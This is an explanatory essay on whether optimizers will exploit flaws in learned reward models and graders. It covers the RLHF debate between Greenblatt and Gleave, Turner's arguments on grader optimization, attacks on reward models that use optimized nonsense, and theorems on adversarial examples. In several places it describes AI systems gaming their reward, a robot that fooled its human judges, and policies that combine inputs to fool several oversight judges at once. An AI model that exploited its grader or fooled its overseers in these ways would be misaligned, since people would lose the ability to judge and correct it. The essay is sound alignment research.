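The FAR AI researchers also don't claim that every learned system will always be exploitable. They count the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They estimate a 20% chance that it will be solved before transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale), a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. Their main worry is that AI helpers may still be exploitable when developers need them to align the first very powerful systems.

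### What the conclusion requires

Learned objectives have some errors. InstructGPT's reward models, for example, mispredicted more than a quarter of the contractors' choices. But a learned objective can have errors everywhere and still be safe to optimize if the errors are small.

To see why, write $r(y)$ for the score of answer $y$, $q(y)$ for its true quality on the same scale, and $e(y) = r(y) - q(y)$ for the error. Let $y^*$ be the best answer and $\hat{y}$ the one with the highest score. Since $r(\hat{y}) \geq r(y^*)$, it follows that

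$$q(y^*) - q(\hat{y}) \;\leq\; e(\hat{y}) - e(y^*)$$

If no error is larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the highest-scoring answer is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. The argument therefore needs at least one large upward error. Accuracy on test data can't rule out such an error, because a reward model could score a million test answers perfectly and still be very wrong about an answer that wasn't among them. Researchers have proved that adversarial inputs must exist in certain mathematical settings, but those settings may not resemble a reward model.

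A large upward error doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring answer is bad, because a reward model might harmlessly overrate excellent answers. Supporters of the argument can reply that a good answer has to be true, relevant and readable, and very few strings are all three. If large errors fell at random across all possible strings, practically all of them would fall on bad answers. But they don't fall at random, because a reward model usually starts as a language model that has learned a lot about what sensible text looks like. It could plausibly make most of its large errors on text that is at least close to sensible.

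The conclusion also requires that the optimizer can reach the bad input, which depends much more on how scores change during the search than on the size of the space. Suppose there is one adversarial string of 2,048 tokens, and the score rises a little whenever one more token is correct. An optimizer could try all 128,256 tokens at each position in turn and find the string in about 263 million evaluations. If the score didn't change until every token was correct, the optimizer would have to guess among $10^{10{,}461}$ strings and would never succeed. Reinforcement learning is further limited because it can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes writes.

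Experiments suggest that reachability varies from model to model. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), researchers attacked process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, by searching for meaningless tokens that would raise the score when added to the reasoning. With 100 added tokens, the average score from one small model rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The average score from a larger model in the same family rose only from 0.29 to 0.35 with 50 tokens, and a third model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.44 with 100. A different method might still find adversarial inputs for the third model, but the result shows that a deliberate search can fail, and ordinary training is usually a less direct search.

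Developers can improve the objective as well as the optimizer, so more capable optimizers will not necessarily find more errors. Larger reward models trained on more data may have fewer reachable flaws. The FAR AI researchers suggested comparing how quickly robustness and capabilities improve as systems grow. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between them will widen and the argument that optimizers will find the flaws will get stronger. If it improves faster, the gap could close. In 2023 they knew of no measurements precise enough to settle this.

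### Does counting strings prove too much?

The number of possible strings doesn't seem to be enough to show that a learned objective has flaws. Every useful machine learning system was trained on a negligible fraction of its possible inputs, including language models that write fluent paragraphs nobody has written before. These systems work on new inputs because training can find general rules. For example, a model that learned the rule for addition from a million examples would be right on all of the roughly $10^{40}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers. A model that hadn't learned the rule could have been trained on the same tiny fraction of pairs, so the fraction doesn't show whether a model has learned it.

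Supporters can reply that a model that generalizes well is usually accurate on the average input, while an optimizer looks for the input with the highest score. Suppose a reward model generalized so well that it badly overrated only one string in every $10^{10{,}000}$. Testing it on random strings would never reveal a mistake, but about $10^{461}$ overrated strings would still exist. The large number of strings is harmless only if the model has learned a rule that is right without exception, as in the addition example, and human preferences are much less likely to reduce to such a rule.

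In *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a leading reward model gave typical nonsense low scores but gave optimized nonsense higher scores than good answers. Random gibberish scored −3.4, while reference answers from GPT-5 averaged 17.5. When the researchers trained a policy to find high-scoring nonsense, its output averaged between 33.6 and 43.8, depending on the version of the attack.

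This is good evidence against judging a reward model by its average behavior, but the attack had an advantage that ordinary training lacks. Zhang and colleagues swapped the policy's tokens for others before the reward model scored them, so the search started from nonsense strings. In RLHF, the policy starts with fluent answers that already score well. To reach the same strings, it might first have to write partly broken text that scores worse, and training would make such text less likely.

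## The view that fresh feedback and limited optimization keep the flaws manageable

Some researchers agree that a fixed reward model has flaws a strong optimizer could find, but they see no reason to train that way. Developers can optimize a little, ask people to compare the new answers, update the reward model, and repeat. In their view, the flaws then make training more expensive but don't make it fail.

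Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued for this view in the comments on FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the essay, replied, and the two continued the discussion in the comments on a second FAR AI essay, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023).

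### A reward model that is right about the current policy

Greenblatt argues that in ordinary RLHF, where people supply new comparisons during training, the reward model only has to predict human preferences among the answers the policy currently writes, and doesn't have to resist every adversarial input. A strong enough search could always find inputs that the reward model overrates, but training moves the policy only a short distance before people compare its new answers, and each round of comparisons makes a bit more optimization safe.

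Gleave restated this as a cycle. The policy starts producing an adversarial input, people see it and mark it down, and the updated reward model stops overrating it. In Gleave's version, enough rounds produce a robust reward model. Greenblatt expected only that the reward model would be mostly right about the current policy, provided people gave feedback often enough.

Gleave agreed with much of this. He described the reward model as a cheaper stand-in for people grading every answer, and adversarial inputs as cases where it fails to predict their grades. Developers ultimately want a good policy, so flaws remaining in the reward model don't matter as long as the feedback has steered the policy well.

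In this view, weakness to adversarial inputs is a problem of *sample efficiency*, meaning how much training achieves per human label. Greenblatt's understanding was that sample efficiency improves as models get larger, and he expected commercial incentives to improve it further. He offered no measurements, and Gleave found such questions hard to discuss without a quantitative comparison. InstructGPT's success is only weak evidence that the cycle of collecting fresh feedback and retraining works, because most of its comparisons came from the starting policies and the cycle barely ran.

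### How many labels correction takes

Gleave's main objection was that this could require an enormous number of extra labels. If the reward model generalizes correctly from each correction, the number of labels might grow linearly with the difficulty of the problem. If most adversarial inputs need their own correction, it could grow exponentially. In that case, he said, developers might as well drop the reward model and train the policy directly on human feedback.

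He doubted that the cycle would generalize well. Deliberate adversarial training had improved models but left them very vulnerable, and he saw no reason to expect better from RLHF, which does it by accident. He was still pessimistic a year later, when Scientific American (2024) quoted him saying that if researchers couldn't fix such flaws in Go, there was little near-term prospect of fixing similar ones in ChatGPT.

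Neither of them gave figures, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose a reward model has $k$ separate weaknesses, such as overrating invented citations or missing punctuation, and an answer can exploit any combination of them. Suppose also that correcting one exploit takes 100 comparisons. If each correction carries over to every answer that exploits the same weakness, the total is $100k$. If each correction fixes only one exact combination, the total is $100(2^k - 1)$. The last column assumes 40 contractors who each make 500 comparisons a day.

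| Weaknesses | Labels, linear case | Labels, exponential case | Time to collect the exponential total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 3,100 | Less than a day |
| 10 | 1,000 | 102,300 | 5 days |
| 20 | 2,000 | 105 million | 14 years |
| 30 | 3,000 | 107 billion | 15,000 years |

But Greenblatt argues that developers only have to correct the combinations the policy reaches. Suppose there are 20 weaknesses and training is so limited that no answer combines more than two of them. There are then 210 possible combinations, and even if each needs its own correction, the contractors can finish in about a day. If training runs long enough for answers to combine up to ten weaknesses, there are 616,665 combinations, and the work takes more than eight years.

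### How far training has to move the policy

Gleave thought RLHF worked well in 2023 because the model had already learned most tasks from its original training on text, so reinforcement learning only had to bring out abilities it already had. He expected trouble when developers wanted a model to do much better than the people who wrote that text, because the policy would need far more updates and people couldn't label enough new answers to keep up. Greenblatt replied that developers could keep collecting comparisons during training, as they already did. Gleave expected them to, but not quickly enough or in large enough volumes, and said developers find the work a nuisance and do as little of it as possible.

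Another commenter questioned Gleave's premise. The commenter argued that predicting human writing well enough probably requires a model to be smarter than the writers, so bringing out abilities the model already has might be enough to reach superhuman performance.

Greenblatt also argued that if labels were as costly as Gleave feared, RLHF would lose out to methods with cheaper, less safe reward signals, such as heavy training on automatically checked outcomes. He took RLHF's commercial popularity as a sign that this wasn't happening. Something like it has since happened for reasoning tasks, where DeepSeek relies on rewards that a program can check. This fits Gleave's expectation that developers would avoid long training against a learned reward, although the DeepSeek team's stated reasons were reward hacking and computing costs, not the price of human labels.

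### What Gleave conceded

In the second exchange, Gleave said he had moved toward Greenblatt's framing. He mostly agreed that in ordinary RLHF, where people repeatedly label answers from recent versions of the policy, weakness to adversarial inputs is equivalent to a sample-efficiency problem. In the worst case, training never settles and the policy moves from one adversarial input to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. In practice, he expected the method to work, given enough human data and some tuning.

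He still thought the inefficiency could matter a great deal. GPT-4 and Claude were much better than models that only imitate internet text, but he considered that a low bar and wouldn't have called either one aligned. He expected a nearly unlimited supply of high-quality labels would have made them much more aligned. He also suspected that people mostly hear about tasks where RLHF succeeds. Where it works badly, commercial pressure would lead developers to build the system anyway, using a less reliable measure of success.

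Greenblatt had asked him to name the serious problem that a need for more labels would cause. He saw no change between GPT-4 and human-level AI that would stop developers from solving it by ordinary trial and error. He had also argued in the first exchange that a policy doesn't need to be clever to exploit a reward model. He therefore expected the failure to appear early, when it only makes the product worse and companies have a strong reason to fix it.

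Gleave's concession applies to a policy whose answers people can judge, and whose mistakes they can correct before any lasting damage.

### People have to recognize the bad answer

Greenblatt acknowledged that people themselves must be hard for the AI to fool, which he called a different problem. If people prefer a bad answer, fresh comparisons raise its score, and collecting more from the same people makes the error worse, so this isn't a sample-efficiency problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* mentions a system that was trained to grasp an object but only appeared to do so, which was enough to fool the people judging it.

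Researchers disagree about how often people will be fooled. Greenblatt has written elsewhere that he is persuaded that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. A contributor to the discussion *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argues that in many situations human ratings are predictably very far from what people want. The same contributor says a reward model can be approximate, provided it is roughly right everywhere. Greenblatt's approach needs the model to be right only about the current policy's answers, which is much easier, but it still fails if people judge those answers badly.

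In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano also says RLHF might fail because consequences are hard to evaluate. A person can usually tell whether a summary is accurate by reading the original. Judging a long computer program or a ten-year investment plan is much harder, because the faults may not show until someone has relied on it.

### Corrections have to keep pace with new exploits

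An optimizer can find flaws quickly. In FAR AI's attack on KataGo, the opponent started from random play and was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time. Against a hardened version it needed 6%. But KataGo stayed fixed throughout the attack, whereas developers using RLHF can pause the policy's training while people label its answers. The risk therefore depends on how many updates the policy receives between rounds of feedback, which the developers choose. More frequent rounds take more money and time, so a company racing a competitor may run too few.

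New comparisons can also miss an exploit that is still rare. If it appears in one answer in 1,000 and people look at 1,000 answers, there is a 37% chance they won't see it. Unless a single instance could do serious harm, this is usually tolerable, because an exploit has to become common before it raises the policy's average score by much, and by then people are very likely to see it.

### Mistakes have to be reversible

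Greenblatt said that he had been assuming low stakes, where no single bad answer matters much. For high stakes, he thought an always-correct reward model would be enough if it checked each output before use, since it would only have to avoid giving a very bad output a decent score. He added that meeting this requirement might look quite different from adversarial robustness as researchers now study it. The requirement is still far stronger than being mostly right about the current policy.

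*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* agrees that some errors are harmless. It gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model gives +1 for arriving and −10 for crashing, but also +3 for circling the block whenever the car sees a certain sequence of stickers on road signs. This flaw might delay a passenger, but it wouldn't cause a crash. Christiano is concerned with cases where harm comes too quickly for anyone to detect or correct it, so the next round of feedback would be too late.

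An error could also do lasting damage to the policy. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behavior even briefly might train a part of the network that works against people's interests. Later corrections might remove that part, or they might only make it better at fooling the training process. Greenblatt guessed that the effect would be slightly bad but mostly unimportant. Neither offered an experiment to settle the question.

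Gleave suggested a way to reduce this risk. Developers would train the policy, collect human comparisons of its answers and update the reward model, then return the policy to its earlier state and repeat the training with the updated reward model. Resetting the policy would remove any exploit that people had caught, and the reward model would only have to avoid rewarding the same exploit again. He expected this to take many more labels than ordinary RLHF, and proposed using the difference to measure the burden of poor robustness. By the second exchange, lasting damage to the policy was no longer central to his view. He said he would still worry about flawed oversight even if developers restarted the policy every time they updated the reward model.

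### When models judge other models

Greenblatt thought the same argument would cover scalable oversight methods such as debate, but Gleave disagreed. Model judges are much cheaper than people, which makes it easier for corrections to keep pace. But developers need them most when the answers are too complex for people to judge unaided. If an answer fools the judge then, people may not notice, and so can't correct the judge.

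Gleave also gave what he considered the strongest argument for Greenblatt's side. These methods already have to handle questions to which a person would answer "I don't know". A model that imitated the person well on other questions, and gave that answer to adversarial inputs, would pass the difficult cases on to the rest of the oversight process. It would only have to recognize such inputs, not score them correctly. Gleave thought recognizing them was unsolved, but plausibly much easier than full robustness, which he suspected was impossible.

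Developers could also use several independent judges of different kinds and investigate whenever one flagged a problem. That works if at least one judge isn't fooled. FAR AI's essay warns that an adversarial input for one model often works on others too, and that a policy could combine inputs aimed at several judges in one answer.

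## The view that an agent with good values need not search for inputs that fool them

Greenblatt and Gleave argued about how to keep a learned objective accurate while a policy trains against it. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked what the trained agent should want and answered in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker.

Turner is more pessimistic about learned objectives than Greenblatt. He is about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader (anything that scores plans) that is secure against the agent it grades, and about 90% confident of this even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent. He concludes that developers shouldn't build agents that want high grades, not that alignment is hopeless. In his view, an agent that wants what the grades are meant to measure has no reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

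### Grader optimization

Many alignment proposals have an actor that proposes plans and a grader that rates them. Developers who want diamonds, for example, would build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, then train the actor to want highly rated plans. Turner calls this *grader optimization*. The actor pursues mainly or only high ratings, and it cares about diamonds only because plans that make them often get high ratings. It would prefer a meaningless plan if the grader rated that plan higher. So the more successfully developers train the actor to have this goal, the harder it searches for the grader's errors.

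The grader can be a rule rather than a physical device. For example, the rule could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while, even though he is dead. The agent looks for plans that the rule overrates, without tampering with the rule.

According to Turner, the problem doesn't seem to get easier with simpler goals. He expects a superintelligent agent to exploit a grader for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry, just as it would one for human values. He takes this as a sign that the difficulty comes from aiming the agent at evaluations, not from the complexity of what people want. He allows one exception, a grader that gives 1 point for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way and 0 for everything else. That grader leaves nothing to exploit, but it is useless for finding plans that the developer couldn't have written down.

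### The mother and her two children

Turner's main example is a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. Suppose she could choose what he cares about. Turner calls the son "evaluation-child" if he cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, and "value-child" if he cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first the two boys behave alike. But as evaluation-child gets to know his mother better, his model of her starts to include her crush on the gym teacher, and it rates a plan slightly higher if he spends time near the teacher. So he works a little less and hangs around the gym a little more. If he became intelligent enough, he might discover that drawing strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He would find this adversarial input by pursuing the goal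 she gave him. Value-child could be just as clever, but the blackboard trick involves no hard work, so he has no reason to use it.

The example assumes that the mother can give her son either goal exactly. It compares what the goals lead to once he has them and leaves open which is harder to instill, the question Turner's critics focused on.

### Choosing among plans and searching all of them

Value-child also rates plans in his head, so it isn't obvious why he differs from his counterpart in the other branch. Turner answers that using a rating is different from wanting a high one. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a rating to have a good day. He would be a grader optimizer only if his one goal were to carry out the plan he would rate as most fun, and he would then have a reason to study how to fool his own sense of fun.

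The optimizer's curse gets worse as an agent compares more plans, but Turner thinks people usually experience only a mild form of it. For example, if he is grumpy when he considers one of three research projects, he may pick the wrong one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him.

However, a short list isn't automatically safe. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who debated the essays with Turner, pointed out that a capable agent's two or three candidate plans won't be random, so their safety depends on the process that produced them.

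In Turner's account of that process, an agent's values also guide what it thinks about. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that simulating a manipulative superintelligence would leave it with a false belief and few diamonds, so it thinks about better ways to make diamonds instead. It doesn't need to rate the detailed manipulative plan correctly, because it never works through the details.

He illustrates this with value-child's morning at school. When the boy's friends start talking about a video game, he predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in math class. So he asks one of them about a homework problem, and the two walk off together. The boy has planned ahead and acted on his values without searching for the plan he would rate highest.

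In a follow-up essay, Turner describes values as a large collection of influences on decisions, each active in some situations. Someone who values candy might have thousands of these, such as reaching for candy when he sees it. If he lost a few of them, he would still value candy. An agent that maximizes a rating over every possible plan is much more vulnerable to errors, because one large error anywhere in the rating can determine which plan it chooses.

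### Reward during training and the goal of the trained agent

Turner's main distinction is between a reward that shapes a policy and a goal that the policy has. Training makes rewarded behavior more likely, but the policy doesn't need to aim at the reward, or even represent it. A developer could give an agent +1 whenever it touches a diamond and end up with an agent that seeks diamonds, shiny objects, or a particular corner of the room. Only an agent that aims at the score itself is a grader optimizer.

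Turner's argument is therefore an objection to proposals in which the finished agent is supposed to want good ratings, not to RLHF. He says he doesn't object to using a grader to train an agent to care about diamonds, and he himself proposes rewarding a pretrained model for collecting them. One proposal he does object to is the approval-directed agent, which chooses whichever action its overseer would rate highest. He thinks this is fairly tame when there are only a few possible actions, but not when an action can be three paragraphs of English. Another essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", but Turner adds that he isn't equally critical of every approach that separates choosing an objective from getting an agent to pursue it.

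The argument also doesn't show that training against a reward model is safe. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both favor answers that the reward model overrates, regardless of the policy's values. A defender of Turner's view granted that developers would still have to reward the agent correctly in all the relevant situations it actually meets, until it is smart enough to steer its own training. This is close to Greenblatt's requirement that the reward model score the current policy's answers accurately.

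### Humans as evidence

Quintin Pope, who works on ideas similar to Turner's, argues that humans are evidence that robust values are unnecessary. Suppose a genie wrote a 30,000-word book optimized to convince a reader that it contained the solution to AI alignment. The reader would probably believe it, whether or not the solution worked. People still pursue their goals despite these weaknesses because they don't look for their own largest errors, and they try to avoid situations that would make them act against their better judgment.

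Pope makes a similar point about ChatGPT. Many inputs make it behave in ways its developers didn't intend, but it doesn't steer itself toward those inputs, so people who aren't trying to break it are mostly unaffected.

Humans show that an agent can plan and pursue long-term goals while having exploitable values, but they are weaker evidence about systems much more capable than people. A person can consider perhaps a few dozen plans for an important decision, and other people are often there to object to a strange one. Nobody has observed how an agent with human-like values behaves when it can examine millions of plans.

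### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which Beren Millidge wrote while at the AI company Conjecture, describes the difference in terms of computation. Direct optimization searches for the best answer anew in each situation, as a chess program does when it works through possible moves. Amortized optimization first learns a mapping from situations to good answers, then applies it. The learning takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little. Model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a policy without planning, is amortized.

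The same reward model can serve either kind. A commenter on the post contrasts best-of-n sampling, which searches again for every prompt, with RLHF, which searches once, during training.

Millidge thinks direct and amortized optimizers have different safety properties. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can find behavior unlike anything it has done before, so the safety of a very powerful one depends almost entirely on its reward function. An amortized agent's behavior depends on its training data and on how the network generalizes from them, and it probably stays fairly close to what the agent has already done. He thinks Turner's account mainly describes amortized agents. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine the two kinds of optimization but rely mostly on the amortized kind, because it takes much less computing power and because humans seem to work that way. He says he is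 highly uncertain about this.

Commenters disputed that amortized agents are safer. One noted that in reinforcement learning, developers would use extra computing power to collect more experience. An agent that explored widely enough would visit the overrated states, get high rewards there and learn to return to them. On this argument, an amortized agent reproduces the results of whatever search happened in training, so it is safer only if training never reached the overrated states.

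### Does a capable planner search against its values anyway?

The LessWrong contributor who warned about planning modules thought that nearly every serious design for a reinforcement learning agent would search for adversarial inputs to its own value model. A defender of Turner's view replied that a planning module isn't an independent agent. The agent gives it particular goals, such as finding a route to a bar, and these needn't include "get the highest output from my value model".

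They argued about "liemonds", imaginary fakes that are much easier to make than diamonds and that the agent's value model can't tell apart from them. The contributor expected a smart agent to discover liemonds and make huge numbers of them. The defender said the agent would study how diamonds form or ask jewelers for them, and that these searches lead to diamonds. The agent could accept a liemond by mistake, but it would have no particular reason to set out to make one.

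The contributor reasonably replied that the agent needn't be deceiving itself. If training left it unable to see any difference in value between real and counterfeit money, then printing counterfeits would satisfy its true values, even though its developers wanted something else. An agent that can think of opening a print shop can probably also think of counterfeiting. As a human parallel, the contributor suggested that someone who values saving lives may come to favor freezing people's heads so that computers can simulate them later, even though they acquired that value without encountering anything like this.

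They did agree about some designs. The defender accepted that an agent that uses tree search (exploring many possible sequences of actions) to find the outcome its value model rates highest is optimizing for that value model. The contributor then proposed an agent that gives each possible history of the world $h$ the probability

$$P(h) = \frac{\exp(U(h)/T)}{\sum_{h'}\exp(U(h')/T)}$$

where $U(h)$ is the value the agent assigns to that history and $T$ is a small number that controls how strongly it favors high values. The agent samples a history and takes the action that occurs in it. Both agreed that $U$ would have to be adversarially robust here.

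The defender's alternative was to draw a limited number of histories from a generator trained on past successes and choose the best of them. Multiplying the generator's probability for $h$ by $\exp(U(h)/T)$ gives the same kind of formula as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the generator as the reference model. Suppose the generator almost always proposes one ordinary history and proposes a bad one one time in a trillion. Under this formula, the bad history becomes as likely as the ordinary one only if its value is about $28T$ higher. Choosing the best of a few drawn histories gives more protection, because a history that isn't drawn can't be chosen, however high its value.

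To illustrate this, the defender bet that if someone drew 10,000 images from a model that generates faces and kept the five that a weak face classifier scored highest, those five would still be faces. That seems likely for images, but a planner is useful partly because it proposes things it hasn't seen before. The contributor saw no reason why the plans a limited agent fails to consider would happen to be the adversarial ones. Experiments with planners and learned value models provide more direct evidence than either thought experiment.

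### Instilling good values may also require a good grader

Shah's main objection was that Turner compared a flawed grader with successfully instilled values. Value-child avoids the problem because his mother gave him the right values. She might instead have raised almost-value-child, who loves challenging work, so he enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, developers who accidentally reward pictures of diamonds, or pretty transparent rocks, could produce an agent that fills the universe with clear quartz. It would pursue the wrong thing as hard as a grader optimizer pursues its score, without trying to fool anybody.

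Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. Two students who care about school in slightly different ways will probably both learn a lot, whereas a single large error in a grader can ruin a search for its top rating. Shah was concerned about values that point to the wrong thing, and hadn't claimed that values must be perfect. He added that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit its errors.

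A defender of Turner's view argued that a grader optimizer needs both the right goal and a grader that its own agent can't exploit, while an agent that values diamonds needs only the right goal. Shah replied that both requirements come from one difficulty, judging the agent's plans accurately. He argued that developers who can't do this will reward the wrong behavior and instill the wrong values, while those who can do it already have the robust grader. He called this a loose argument, since judging plans 80% well might be enough to instill good values, while a grader optimizer might need more than 99%.

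That possible gap is the strongest argument for Turner's position, because a training error can be decisive if the agent searches for it but does limited damage otherwise. Neither side had measurements of either number. The defender concluded that agents with direct values seemed more promising on balance, but not obviously so. Shah expected most of the AI systems that people align in the near to medium term to have direct goals, even if developers use methods such as debate to train them.

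They also disagreed about whether grader optimization defeats itself. Turner said that it wastes effort, because one part of the system tries to trick another part that tries not to be tricked. Shah answered that the agent itself may have no such conflict, because if it only wants high scores, a trick that produces them is a success. The defender conceded this for agents that can't regard their grader as mistaken, though the conflict with the people who built the agent remains.

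### Competition, and training that produces grader optimizers

Even if agents like value-child are safer, developers may not build them if an agent that searches all plans for the best one would outperform them with the same resources. Turner thinks such an agent would do worse, because it has to use computation to defend itself against the terrible plans it finds, while an agent that avoids those parts of the search saves that computation.

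Millidge notes that direct optimization is extremely effective in board games but has struggled in settings with many possible actions, a lot of randomness or hidden information. The gap was closing, though, mostly through programs such as AlphaGo that combine search with learned guesses about good moves. Commercial pressure could therefore favor agents that do some direct search against a learned value model, the design that both sides thought needed robust values.

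Training might also produce a grader optimizer that nobody intended. Turner told Shah that he didn't expect this. The contributor who raised liemonds was less sure, at least for methods in which a learned value model trains the policy in detail. If the value model overrates blue diamonds, the policy may pick up that preference and later use a bucket of blue paint it finds. The defender replied that a policy learns only from situations it has met, so one that never made counterfeit money in training never got a reward that would make it want to. But the policy could still learn from errors in the value model that it meets during training.

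The Conjecture post acknowledges that an amortized system could learn to do direct optimization internally, because search is the best way to produce good answers to some problems. Millidge thought this was hard for the networks of the time, which process each input in a fixed number of steps, but he warned that a model could get around the limit by writing notes to itself. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 have since made this common by reasoning at length in writing before they answer. This makes search easier but doesn't determine what a model searches for. A model that compares ten proofs to find a correct one is searching, but it is a grader optimizer only if it looks for the proof that would get the highest score, whether or not that proof is correct.

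### Fooling an agent from outside

Turner admits that value-child can still be fooled. Another participant suggested that the boy might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and die after asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake, and claims only that the boy wouldn't be looking for it.

Parts of an agent can also mislead each other. Turner imagines a person whose desire for luxury leads them to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase would stimulate the economy and help people, so that it also appeals to their altruism. He compares this to motivated reasoning in humans and expects it to disappear in agents smart enough to settle conflicts between their own values.

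Being smart may not protect an agent from a capable enemy. Turner expects value-child to be fooled by adversarial inputs if somebody who wants less hard work in the world controls what it sees and hears. An agent that reads web pages and messages from strangers could face the same problem whenever one of those strangers wants to manipulate it, even if its values are good.

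## Whether adversarial inputs must exist: the mathematical results

Turner expects every grader that developers build to have exploitable errors, and the argument about strong optimizers depends on the same being true of every learned objective. Several researchers have tried to prove something like this. Most of their theorems concern classifiers and adversarial inputs in the narrow sense, so they are about the distance from an ordinary input to the nearest one with a different label. Each theorem relies on an assumption about the data, and researchers mainly disagree about whether real data satisfy it.

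### Mistakes close to every point on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied artificial data that they could describe exactly. Each point lies on one of two spheres with the same center, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a space with $n$ dimensions. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They proved that if it gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most about

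$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33 divided by 22.4, or about 0.10. Two random points on the same sphere are typically about 1.4 apart, so a typical point is much closer to a mistake than to any other typical point. Lowering the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21. With 50,000 dimensions and a 1% error rate, it is 0.01.

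This happens because nearly all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, a random point is usually only about 0.045 above or below the equator. To keep its mistakes as far as possible from all other points, a classifier would have to gather them in a cap around one pole. But there is so little area near the pole that a cap covering 1% of the sphere has to extend down to a height of 0.10, which is a short distance from almost every point on the sphere. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

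This result depends on the classifier making some mistakes. A rule that calls a point "inner" if its distance from the center is below 1.15 makes none. Gilmer and colleagues found that a simple network could also learn a perfect boundary from about 50 million points. Trained on a million points, the same kind of network had an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$ but still had adversarial inputs. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly perfect, robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. The geometry therefore makes rare mistakes easy to reach, but it doesn't force a classifier to make them.

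Real images also aren't spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covered 1% of images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. The mistakes of an ordinary trained network were about 1.3 away, so it was much more vulnerable than its error rate required.

Text is a sequence of discrete tokens, so a version of the result for bit strings is closer to the case of language models. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a proof that, if all strings of $n$ bits are equally likely, an adversary who can change a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ can raise a classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that is about 116 changes. In written language, however, strings are far from equally likely.

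### Limits that apply to every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved limits that hold even for a classifier that makes no mistakes on its data. In their main case, an image has $n$ pixels with values between 0 and 1. For each class $c$, $U_c$ is the highest density that its images reach, where 1 means that they are spread evenly over all possible images. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is then either misclassified or within a distance $\epsilon$ of an image with another label, with probability at least

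$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

MNIST images have 784 pixels, so no two are more than 28 apart. If a class were spread evenly over the whole cube of possible images, the formula would give 99.97% for a distance of 1. If the class instead filled a smaller cube, with each pixel's value staying within a range 0.9 wide, that cube would have about $10^{-36}$ of the volume. $U_c$ would then be about $10^{36}$, and the formula would give no guarantee until $\epsilon$ reached about 3.6. With a range 0.5 wide, it would give none until about 9.3. Real digits are much more concentrated than either, because neighboring pixels usually have similar values.

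Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a large number of dimensions isn't enough to cause the problem. Their example enlarges every MNIST image by replacing each pixel with a two-by-two block of identical pixels. This quadruples the number of dimensions, but it doubles both the length of the image as a vector and the change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so fooling it is exactly as hard as before relative to the image. They concluded that the limits depend on how varied the images in a class are, how strong the adversary is and how one measures the size of a change, and they called the question of inevitability "ill-posed". They also noted that a classifier that may answer "I don't know" escapes the theorem, although an adversary could still push good images into that category.

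Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a generator makes every image from $d$ random numbers drawn from the bell curve. Changing the numbers by some distance changes the image by at most $L$ times that distance. For any classifier that gives no single label to more than half the images, at least 83% of images are within $2L$ of one with a different label. A typical image has a length of at least $\sqrt{d-1}$, after rescaling. With $L = 1$ and $d = 10{,}000$, a change of 2 in an image of length 100 would usually be enough to change its label.

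Under the same assumption, accurate classifiers share vulnerabilities. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of pictures, and no label is too common, at least 73% of pictures have a single change of size $2L$ or less that alters both classifiers' labels. A second accurate classifier would therefore help only a little as a check.

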